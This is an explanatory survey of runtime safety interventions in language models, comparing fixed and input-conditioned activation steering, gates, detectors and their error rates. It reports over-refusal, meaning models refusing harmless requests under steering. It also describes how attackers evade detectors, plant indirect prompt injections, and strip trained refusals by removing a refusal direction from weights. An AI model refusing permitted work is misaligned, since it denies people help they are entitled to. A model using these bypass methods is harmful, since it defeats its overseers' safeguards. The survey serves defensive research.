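# Fixed and input-conditioned runtime safety interventions in deployed language models

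## What a runtime intervention changes, and what makes it fixed or conditional

A runtime safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to what a deployed language model computes or returns, to prevent harmful behaviour. A fixed intervention makes the same change on every request, so it also affects the harmless requests that make up most traffic. In a conditional intervention, whether the change happens and how large it is depend on the request. This requires a detector, which makes mistakes and which an attacker can try to fool.

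Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, list five places to intervene: the model's weights, the prompt, the token embeddings, the activations, and the decoding step that picks the next word. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort the main methods into three groups: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes only the activations. Steering is easy to reverse, since stopping the edit restores the original model.

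### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, the embedding, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h. In Llama 3.1 8B, h is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

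A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It adds to it, twice. The attention step adds information drawn from this token and the ones before it, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then adds the result of processing the token on its own:

h̃ = h + Attention(h and the activations of earlier tokens)

next h = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Every layer takes the running total as input, so a vector added at a middle layer affects all the layers after it and, through attention, later tokens.

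Steering relies on the hypothesis that models represent many concepts as directions in this space. Ostermann and colleagues' argument works as long as roughly linear structure is common and stable, even if the hypothesis does not hold everywhere.

Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting one set of average activations from another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, they subtracted the average activation for the harmless set from the average for the harmful set. This gave one candidate vector per layer and position. Wording and subject vary within both sets and largely cancel out, so the difference in means keeps what consistently separates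 the two sets. They then used 32 further prompts of each kind to choose a vector that produced refusals when added, suppressed refusals when removed, and otherwise changed little.

The two sets of prompts determine what the direction represents. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues repeated the subtraction for 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too incomplete to answer. The resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. "The refusal direction" is therefore one of several related but distinct directions.

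### Adding and removing a direction

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that harmful prompts averaged (3,2) and harmless prompts (3,1). The difference in means is r = (0,1). Now take a request whose activation is h = (3,1). Adding r at a dose α of 2 gives

h' = h + αr = (3,1) + 2·(0,1) = (3,3).

A dose of 1 would have moved this request exactly onto the harmful average. A dose of 2 overshoots it. Removing r means subtracting whatever component h has along it, which for a vector of length 1 is

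h' = h − (h·r)r = (3,1) − 1·(0,1) = (3,0).

Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing a direction is suited to reducing an unwanted behaviour that the direction represents.

Doses do not transfer from one model to another. Joad and colleagues scaled their directions to length 1, then needed α = 100 on Gemma-2-9B but only 2.5 on Llama-3-8B. A dose can be interpreted only if the model, layer and vector are also known.

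Removal follows a fixed rule, but the size of the edit depends on the input. It moves an activation of (3,5) by 5 and leaves one of (3,0) unchanged, so the second number is zero in both. Addition at dose 2 would move both by 2. Zero is also not necessarily neutral. In the example, the second number averages 1 for harmless prompts, so removal moves even a typical harmless activation to a value that is not the average for either set of prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this objection and reports that removal made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

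Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), uses a direction associated with a chatbot's default assistant persona. If an activation's component along that direction is below a minimum τ, the method raises it to τ. Otherwise, it leaves the activation unchanged. The same operation runs on every input but has no effect on many of them.

### The general form

One formula covers most of these edits:

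h' = h + g(h)·α·v

Here v is the steering vector, α is the dose, and g(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the activation h. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to compare earlier methods.

If g is always 1, the edit is fixed. *IDEEA* (2026) calls this "input-independent steering". If g can be only 0 or 1, it is a gate. The system computes a score from the activation, compares it with a threshold, and applies either the whole edit or none of it. CAST, a method by Lee and colleagues, works this way. If g can take any value between 0 and 1, the edit is graded. For instance, the method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces the strength linearly to zero as a prompt becomes less similar to the examples used to compute the vector. A developer can evaluate g once per request or at every token.

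The table applies five rules to the two averages from the example, (3,1) for harmless prompts and (3,2) for harmful ones.

| Rule | Harmless average (3,1) becomes | Harmful average (3,2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition at dose 2 | (3,3) | (3,4) |
| Removal | (3,0) | (3,0) |
| Capping: raise the second number to at least 1.5 | (3,1.5) | (3,2) |
| Gate: add at dose 2 if the second number exceeds 1.5 | (3,1) | (3,4) |
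| Graded: add at dose 2, with g a quarter of the second number | (3,1.5) | (3,3) |

The gate gives the cleanest result on averages, but real prompts vary around them. A harmful request at 1.4 would get no edit, while a harmless one at 1.6 would get the full edit. The graded rule avoids this abrupt change, but it moves the harmless average a little and the harmful average less than the gate does.

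Some methods use more than a single number g. Fereidouni and colleagues add a separate switch for each number in the activation. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces g(h)·v with a trained matrix multiplied by h, so the whole edit depends on the input. Both methods are still input-conditioned, because the current input determines the presence, strength or direction of the change.

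It makes more sense to count removal as fixed, even though that description, read literally, also fits it. Removal applies the same linear operation everywhere and has no test meant to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones. Capping is harder to classify because it has a threshold, but the threshold marks a typical range for the persona and does not come from a detector of harmful requests.

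### Known origins and rerouted weights

Two further designs are neither clearly fixed nor clearly conditional. The first limits the edit to tokens of a known origin. An agent that reads email receives some text from its user and some from strangers, and the surrounding software already tracks which is which. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) sorts tokens by origin into four levels of trust, from the operator's instructions down to outside documents. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed 90 degrees in each pair of dimensions, which would turn (3,1) into (−1,3). The model is then fine-tuned to use the difference. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) needs no fine-tuning and subtracts one constant vector from every token that a tool returns.

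Such an edit depends on the label, not on what the text says. If the software labels a stranger's email correctly, the stranger cannot reword it to make it count as the user's own instruction. This is why these edits count as fixed for every token of a declared kind.

Representation rerouting is also hard to classify as fixed or conditional. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train a model once so that activations leading to harmful output diverge from those of the original model, while activations on ordinary text stay close to them. After training, the weights are fixed for every input, and there is no separate g(h) for an operator to read, log or adjust. The intended behaviour is still conditional, because the training is meant to have an effect only on harmful material, and only testing can establish whether it does.

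### Detecting is separate from acting

A system can also examine a request without editing any activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe, a small linear classifier that reads the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and uses its output to block exchanges. Anthropic protects a later model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that are separate AI systems. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice.

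One safeguard on Fable 5, which targets requests for help with building frontier language models, changed from a hidden edit to a switch of model while keeping the same purpose. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes the original description, which said a detected request would lead to "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" without the user's knowledge. Two days after the launch, the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) recorded a replacement that switches to an Opus model. A detector's accuracy therefore doesn't determine what the system should do with a detection, and it is little evidence of the quality of any edit that follows.

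### Counting successes and errors

Joad and colleagues sort outcomes into four groups by whether a prompt is harmful or benign and whether the model refuses or complies. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and over-refusal is the share of benign prompts that it refuses. The two rates should be considered together because both rose when Joad and colleagues increased the dose along any of their 11 directions, and both came close to their maximum at high doses.

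Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour. The figure depends on how success is judged. A search for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" cannot distinguish a harmful answer from an incoherent one. The figure also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so Russinovich rejects any configuration that reaches zero this way.

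A detector produces a false positive when it flags a harmless request and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. Neither error by itself determines what the user sees. A false positive leads to over-refusal if the system blocks flagged requests, but it may lead only to a somewhat weaker answer if the system switches models. After a false negative, the model may still refuse because of its training.

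When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a detector that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about one flag in a hundred is correct. Developers therefore aim for much lower false-positive rates on ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its systems at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of user conversations with chatbots.

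### What an attacker can reach

An attack success rate also means little unless readers know what access the attacker had. A user with only a text interface can send requests, read the answers and try again, but cannot see activations or scores. A visible refusal or a notice of a switch still reveals that a safeguard acted.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for an agent to read them. This attacker has less access because they control neither the system prompt nor the user's request, and they may never see the output.

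Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without its runtime edits and classifiers, because these are extra code around the model. Runtime safeguards therefore protect mainly where the developer keeps the weights and serves the model itself. Trained refusals can be disabled too. Arditi and colleagues did this in six open models by editing the weights, with no further training and no examples of harmful answers. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the edited models complied with 61% to 80% when run without a system prompt. With the default system prompt, they complied with 4% to 84%, while the unedited models complied with at most 9.5%.

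An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and adjusts the attack to it, but even one who knows a great deal may have little access to the system. Russinovich's strongest simulated attacker has the exact vector and dose and can run computations on a copy of the defended model, but can reach the agent only through text that a tool returns.

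## The case for one fixed edit

An attacker who knows that a safeguard depends on a detector can search for wording that the detector misses, and a single miss leaves the safeguard off. A fixed edit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a detector. Russinovich edits every token that a tool returns because then "there is no detection decision for the attacker to flip". The edit can still fail, since the vector it adds is constant and an attack may be strong enough to outweigh it. Russinovich concedes that the defense's sensitivity still depends on the dose, or strength, of the edit.

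A fixed edit is also simpler to test. A gated system contains an edited model, an unedited model and a rule for choosing between them, and all three need checking. A fixed edit leaves only one model, so a benchmark run measures what every user gets. Developers also have no classifier to retrain when attacks or ordinary traffic change.

A fixed edit adds very little computation. Adding a vector at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes 4,096 additions per token, while the model performs roughly eight billion multiplications. Removing a direction can add no computation at runtime, because a developer can make an equivalent change to the weights once, as Arditi and colleagues showed.

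### From activation addition to refusal

Joad and colleagues trace the method to two papers from 2023. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues extracted directions for concepts by contrasting sets of prompts. Turner and colleagues showed that adding a direction while a model runs can change its behaviour without optimisation. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) then applied the technique to behaviours that matter for safety, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

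Arditi and colleagues' 2024 result made refusal the obvious target for a fixed edit. They suppressed refusals by removing a single direction from the models' activations at every layer, but adding it at just one layer was enough to induce them. This suggested that a developer could add the direction on every input as a safeguard.

Later work found that refusal occupies more than one dimension. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains all combinations of a set of basis directions with non-negative weights. In Gemma 2 2B, the cones became noticeably less effective at five dimensions. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent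 a request as harmful while answering it.

The extra dimensions are a smaller problem for inducing refusal than for disabling it. Wollschläger and colleagues found that most directions induced refusal in Qwen 2.5 models, even in their larger cones, but that disabling refusal was harder.

### Narrowing the edit

A fixed edit first requires choosing a layer and a dose. Joad and colleagues chose the smallest dose that produced refusals on at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal under a ceiling. Suitable vectors can be scarce. Wollschläger and colleagues screened difference-in-means vectors from every layer and token position they considered in Qwen 2.5 7B, and only one induced refusal with acceptably small side effects.

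A developer can also remove the part of refusal that makes a model reject harmless requests. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts from three sets of 128 prompts: harmful, harmless, and harmless but alarmingly worded, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Subtracting the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the alarmingly worded ones gives a false-refusal vector, w. This vector overlaps with true refusal, and removing it from Llama 2 7B Chat raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%.

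Their solution, known as Surgical, is to subtract the overlap first. Take the earlier example, where harmless prompts average (3,1) and the true refusal direction is r = (0,1). If alarming but harmless prompts average (5,1.8), then w = (2,0.8), and

w' = w − (w·r)r = (2,0.8) − 0.8·(0,1) = (2,0).

Removing w' from an activation erases the component along w' and leaves the component that carries true refusal unchanged. With this corrected vector, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 3.1% of the harmful requests, while its compliance with a hard set of harmless requests rose from 14.8% to 65.6%. A developer who wants a more permissive model can subtract only part of the overlap when correcting the vector.

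Surgical makes a model refuse less, so by itself it corrects overcaution but adds no protection. Across five models, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell by about one point at most. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly in some of the models. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, it rose from 4% to 6% on a separate set of 100 requests.

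Jailbreak Antidote, by contrast, pushes towards refusal but touches few coordinates. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activation at each prompt's last token. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction d along which the pooled activations vary most. This is a safety direction only if the difference between harmful and harmless prompts dominates that variation. A mask m keeps the largest 5% or so of the numbers in d and sets the rest to zero. At chosen layers, the method adds the result to the last token of every new prompt:

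h' = h + α(d ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 5% mask changes about 205 of the 4,096 numbers.

Shen and colleagues tested nine models against ten attack methods. The average attack success rate fell from 38.6% to zero on Llama 3 70B, but only from 36.9% to 22.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. A judge comparing answers to ordinary instructions preferred the edited versions of both models slightly more than half the time. This is good evidence that the edit doesn't reduce quality in general, but it reveals little about harmless requests that look harmful. Editing all the coordinates at the same α reduced answer quality sharply. Part of the mask's benefit may come from making the edit smaller overall, since zeroing 95% of a vector's coordinates also shortens it. The choice of coordinates still matters, because keeping the largest usually worked better than keeping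 a random set of the same size.

Another option is to use a separate vector for each kind of harm. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) builds each vector from harmful questions in one category, such as physical harm, and harmless questions on the same topics. The method averages a layer's attention output over each set, subtracts the harmful average from the harmless one, and adds a multiple of the difference at that layer for every token. One variant discards the half of the question pairs whose activations differ least, on the grounds that they carry little signal. The aim is for the model to answer safely on the same topic rather than refuse.

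On Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 80–92.5% to zero in all three categories tested. Coherence scores also fell by 33% to 41%, so some answers may have counted as safe only because the text was broken. *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) got better results with general harmless instructions in place of the topic-matched questions. Unsafe answers again fell to zero, while coherence rose in one category and fell by 7% and 15% in the other two. These scores come from answers to harmful questions, so they don't measure the effect on ordinary requests.

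Someone also has to decide which category vector to use. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a character in a crime-themed game, who must be able to discuss crime but should avoid certain other subjects. The game's developer can choose the vectors once. A general chatbot would need either all the vectors at once or a detector to choose among them, and the edit is no longer fixed if a detector chooses it.

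Finally, the developer can limit the edit to tokens of known origin. CounterSteer does this, so a request that involves no tool output runs exactly as it would without the edit. Its vector is the difference in means between episodes in which a model followed an instruction planted in retrieved text and paired episodes in which it resisted one.

### Why harmless requests move too

The main objection to any fixed edit that adds refusal is that it also pushes harmless prompts towards refusal. Sheng and colleagues argue that this makes plain steering infeasible in real deployments. They describe Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote as "vector calibration", which aims the vector better but still applies it to every prompt. Their plots show that Surgical considerably shifts the activations of harmless prompts. A method against false refusals has to shift the activations of some harmless prompts, so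 a shift is not in itself an error, and the dispute has to be settled by how the model behaves.

A simplified model shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever a score w·h exceeds a threshold, where w is now a direction set by training. After a fixed addition, the score becomes

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

The last term is the same for every request, so the edit has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, a disguised harmful request scores 1.4, and an alarming but harmless one scores 1.6. Raising all scores by 0.5 makes the model refuse only the harmless request, and raising them by 0.7 makes it refuse both. No increase makes the model refuse only the harmful request. Choosing a different v changes only the dose needed to reach a given increase.

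Real models are not linear after the edited layer, which leaves room for a better vector to help.

### Does a better vector solve the problem?

Researchers initially hoped that sparse autoencoders would supply cleaner directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained one with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They listed the features that were active while the model refused a single harmful request, tested which ones increased refusals, and held the most effective one at a constant high value on all inputs. When the feature would otherwise be inactive, this amounts to adding a fixed vector.

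The table compares their results with those for a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Intervention | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
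| Refusal feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Refusal feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The lower test scores seem to come from forcing a feature to a high value, at least with this fairly small autoencoder, and not from anything specific to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the loss. The steered model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Amplifying an unrelated feature for philosophy also lowered the scores, in some cases more than the refusal feature did. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, with its MMLU score falling from 68.0% to 59.1%.

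Wang and colleagues removed the corrected false-refusal direction from Llama 2 7B Chat and added the true-refusal direction, hoping to make the model safer while keeping the gain in helpfulness. The addition reduced compliance with harmful requests, but it also reduced compliance with alarming but harmless ones and worsened results on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and a test of text prediction. They concluded that removing a direction is more precise than adding one.

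Joad and colleagues' 11 directions provide a more direct test of the reply. At high doses, the model refuses nearly every prompt, which would hide any difference between vectors, so the lower doses on Gemma-2-9B are more informative. At α = 10, the 11 vectors made the model refuse 89% to 97% of harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of harmless ones. Raising α to 30 increased refusals of harmful prompts by at most six percentage points for any vector and refusals of harmless prompts by 14 to 53 points. The dose mattered far more than the choice of vector, roughly as the simplified model predicts. The unedited model had handled half the prompts in each class wrongly, so these rates do not apply to ordinary traffic.

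Fixed edits look better at low strength. On Llama-3-8B, a general safety vector at α = 0.75 raised the refusal rate from 44% to 57% on harmful prompts and from 26% to 32% on harmless ones. The gain deserves some caution, because Joad and colleagues built the test set in a way that implies both rates should have started at 50%.

The best evidence for the reply comes from Wollschläger and colleagues, who replaced the difference in means with a vector found by gradient descent. They trained the vector so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, while removing it would make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged. They then added the vector to Gemma 2 2B at a range of strengths. At every strength, the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was at least as good as with the difference in means.

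These two findings are compatible. Joad and colleagues varied the prompts but mostly kept the averaging method, whereas gradient descent adjusts the vector according to its effect on later layers, so it can exploit their nonlinearity. The objective also trains the vector to cause refusals of harmless requests when it is added, so an objective designed for selectivity might do better still. So far, the measured improvement in the trade-off between added refusal and over-refusal comes from one model with two billion parameters, and over-refusal still rises with steering strength. A better vector adds refusal with less harm to ordinary requests, but there is no good evidence yet that it eliminates that harm.

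## Conditional steering: switching or scaling the edit for each input

In the earlier example, a fixed edit could not make the model refuse a disguised harmful request that scored 1.4 without also making it refuse a harmless one that scored 1.6. Conditional steering multiplies the push by g(h), a number computed from the request's own activation, so the score becomes

w·h + g(h)·α(w·v).

Suppose g is 1 for the harmful request and 0 for the harmless one. A push of 0.7 then raises the harmful request's refusal score to 2.1, above the refusal threshold of 2, and leaves the harmless one's at 1.6. Before the push, the harmless request has the higher score, so g has to use some other information in the activations. Conditional methods differ mainly in where they get this information and how they use it to set the strength of the push.

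### How CAST works

In conditional activation steering (CAST), Lee and colleagues use two vectors at each layer, a behaviour vector to induce refusal and a condition vector to detect a class of prompts.

The behaviour vector was built from 100 everyday requests in the Alpaca dataset. Each request was combined with 100 pairs of typical openings, one refusing and one complying, which gave 10,000 pairs. The vector is the first principal component of the activations at these openings, after subtracting their mean. Both halves of a pair contain the same request, so the vector represents the act of refusing and not a harmful subject.

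To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each one with a random Alpaca instruction. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each prompt, then extracted the first principal component as before.

When a request arrives, CAST projects its activation h onto the condition vector c and computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection. The projection always lies on the line through c, so the score simplifies to

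score = |h·c| / (|h||c|),

which is the cosine between h and c without its sign. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through tanh, a function that compresses large values.) Take c = (0,1) and the two averages from the earlier example. The harmless average (3,1) scores 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the harmful average (3,2) scores 2/√13, or about 0.55. A threshold of 0.45 separates them.

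CAST runs this check once, when the model first processes the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST adds the behaviour vector on every later pass, so the vector affects each token of the answer. CAST does not check the answer, so a harmful answer to a prompt that looked harmless gets no edit.

A grid search over the first half of the model's layers finds the layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below the threshold) that give the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags. The search has to include the direction because harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones at some layers and lower at others. Thresholds, like steering doses, do not transfer from one model to another. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Llama 3 8B, CAST steers when the score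 at layer 7 is below 0.048. In Zephyr Beta, it steers when the score at layer 2 is above 0.558.

Lee and colleagues chose the dose and the layers for the behaviour vector by hand.

### What the CAST test measured

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The table gives the share of prompts that five of the models refused with no edit, with the behaviour vector always on, and with CAST.

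| Model | Harmful: unedited | Harmful: always on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unedited | Harmless: always on | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
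| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |

The gate removed nearly all the over-refusal that the fixed edit caused, but it also reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 7 to 15 percentage points in these five models. Danube's low refusal rate on harmful prompts was mainly due to the behaviour vector. Even with the fixed edit, Danube refused only 77.1% of them, so a perfect gate would not have helped much. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which its developer had trained for safety, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

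This is good evidence that a gate can work when new prompts resemble those used to set it, but the test covered only that case. The harmful test prompts came from Sorry-Bench, and a language model wrote the harmful training prompts from seeds in the same benchmark. The harmless prompts in both sets came from Alpaca. The test included no jailbreaks, and Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaSteer* that CAST handles jailbreaks poorly because they imitate harmless requests.

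Lee and colleagues also defined refusal broadly. They counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any word from a list that included "harmful" and "illegal", so a harmful answer with a warning could count as a refusal.

### Combining and reversing conditions

A developer can combine several condition vectors in one CAST rule, for example to add refusal if a prompt matches either hate speech or legal advice. Each condition keeps its own layer and threshold. To test such rules, Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite Alpaca prompts to fit five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health. They used 700 prompts per category for training and 500 for testing. With the rules, the model refused prompts in the chosen categories and kept answering ordinary ones. A rule can also subtract the behaviour vector to suppress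 refusals in a category. Rules that suppressed some refusals while adding others worked less well, because the two sets of conditions could conflict.

Each added condition also adds false positives. If five conditions each wrongly flagged a different 1% of harmless prompts, a rule that joined them with OR would wrongly flag 5%.

Reversing the comparison makes CAST act on every prompt that does not match. The developer of a health assistant can use a single health vector and add refusal to everything else, without listing the forbidden subjects. This worked on four categories absent from training: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. It worked better when the permitted category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, because hate speech is easier to distinguish from other subjects. The approach suits a narrow product, where refusing an unfamiliar request does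 little harm, better than a general assistant, which has no single permitted subject to match.

### Why thresholds shift between domains

The grid search finds a threshold between two sets of training prompts, but it doesn't determine on which side a third kind of text will fall. For example, a mathematics prompt with an activation of (1,1) has the same second number as the harmless average, but its score is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is higher than the harmful average's 0.55. A cosine depends on the whole activation, so a change unrelated to harm can move a prompt across the threshold.

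In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found this problem in Llama 3.1 8B. CAST's search selected layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25, and many problems from GSM8K and MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions, scored on the side of the threshold that triggers steering. Sheng and colleagues had already found that most of the mathematics prompts fell in the region CAST treats as harmful in the same model. Two independent reproductions make a simple implementation error less likely.

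More training prompts of the same kind would probably not help, because Lee and colleagues found that CAST's performance levelled off quickly as they added data. Adding mathematics to the harmless training prompts might fix this failure, but the developer would also have to anticipate every other domain.

Kwon and colleagues also tested Latent Guard, a gate that compares a request with a harmful prototype and a harmless one. They built the harmful prototype from MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful prompts, and the harmless one from Alpaca. The gate missed many of the harmful prompts in two other collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The two gates erred in opposite directions, but both boundaries depended on reference prompts that did not represent the new domain. Because MaliciousInstruct is small, the result may understate what a prototype-based gate can do.

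### ALTSTEER's gate and staged edit

ALTSTEER's own gate measures alignment with refusal instead of harmfulness. At each layer, Kwon and colleagues take the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average for harmful prompts that it answers. Both sets are harmful, so the difference mostly reflects refusal. For a new request, the gate computes the cosine between this vector and the activation of the last token, then averages over all L layers:

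s = (1/L)·Σ cos(h_l, v_l)

ALTSTEER steers the model if s is positive and leaves it unedited otherwise. The rule needs no threshold search, and averaging over layers makes it less sensitive to any one of them. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a version that used only one layer triggered steering on nearly every input.

The table shows the effect of moving the threshold away from zero.

| Threshold | Llama 3.1 8B: precision | Llama 3.1 8B: recall | Qwen 2.5 7B: precision | Qwen 2.5 7B: recall |
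|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 64.7% | 96.7% | 41.1% | 96.7% |
| 0 | 95.9% | 76.5% | 98.9% | 80.6% |
| +0.1 | 100% | 67.4% | 99.9% | 59.3% |

In both models, a threshold of zero gave the highest accuracy of the five tested. This is an empirical result, since a cosine of zero isn't inherently the midpoint between harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen, lowering the threshold by only 0.1 cuts precision by more than half.

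The gate's more basic limitation as a safeguard is that it measures how far the model already leans towards refusing, so it is least likely to fire on a harmful request that the model is about to answer. Consistent with this, ALTSTEER barely changed refusal rates on Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 93.5% to 92.3% on AdvBench and from 74.9% to 73.8% on BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts.

What ALTSTEER changes is the content of a refusal. Kwon and colleagues build a second vector from two kinds of answer to the same harmful prompts, subtracting the average for bare refusals from the average for refusals that explain the problem and suggest a safe alternative. They then remove this vector's overlap with the refusal vector, by the same subtraction that Surgical uses. If i is the number of tokens generated so far and T is the maximum length, the two doses are

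refusal dose = a·(1 − √(i/T))

alternative dose = b·(1 + √(i/T)).

For Llama, a is 1.5, b is 1.0 and T is 512. The two doses are 1.5 and 1.0 at the start of the answer, 0.75 and 1.5 by token 128, and 0 and 2.0 at the maximum length. The first dose secures the refusal early on, and the second steers the later text towards an explanation.

On JailbreakBench, the share of Llama's answers that both refused and offered an alternative rose from 13% to 81%. Across four sets of harmful prompts, the share that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but the share that offered an alternative and also leaked harmful information rose from about 2% to more than 13%. A longer answer gives the model more opportunity to reveal something harmful. The order of the two pushes limits this risk, since using the alternative vector alone produced more leakage. Qwen 2.5 7B already explained most of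 its refusals, and its share of safe alternatives fell from 84.3% to 83.1%.

### AdaSteer's two coefficients

A gate applies the same dose to every request that it flags. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks need a stronger push than others before the model refuses, and that the necessary dose is roughly predictable from the activation. AdaSteer therefore computes two doses for each request:

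h' = h + λ_r·v_r + λ_c·v_c

The first term pushes towards refusal and the second towards compliance. The refusal vector v_r is again the difference between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. To set λ_r, Zhao and colleagues measure a request's position along this vector, starting from the average of the answered harmful prompts:

p_r = (h − average)·v_r

The further a request lies in the negative direction, the stronger the steering it needs. The researchers took harmful prompts that the model answered, increased the steering strength until it refused, and fitted a straight line relating each prompt's position to the strength required. They needed only 15 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 5 for Gemma 2 9B. They then adjusted the line using four jailbreaks and a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

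For Llama, the fitted rule is

λ_r = −0.02·p_r − 1.2, with a minimum of 0.08 and a maximum of 0.22.

The dose rises from its minimum at a position of −64 to its maximum at −71. Average positions for the types of input tested ranged from −26 to −75, so many requests receive the minimum or maximum dose, and the graded rule works much like a switch between a weak dose and a strong one.

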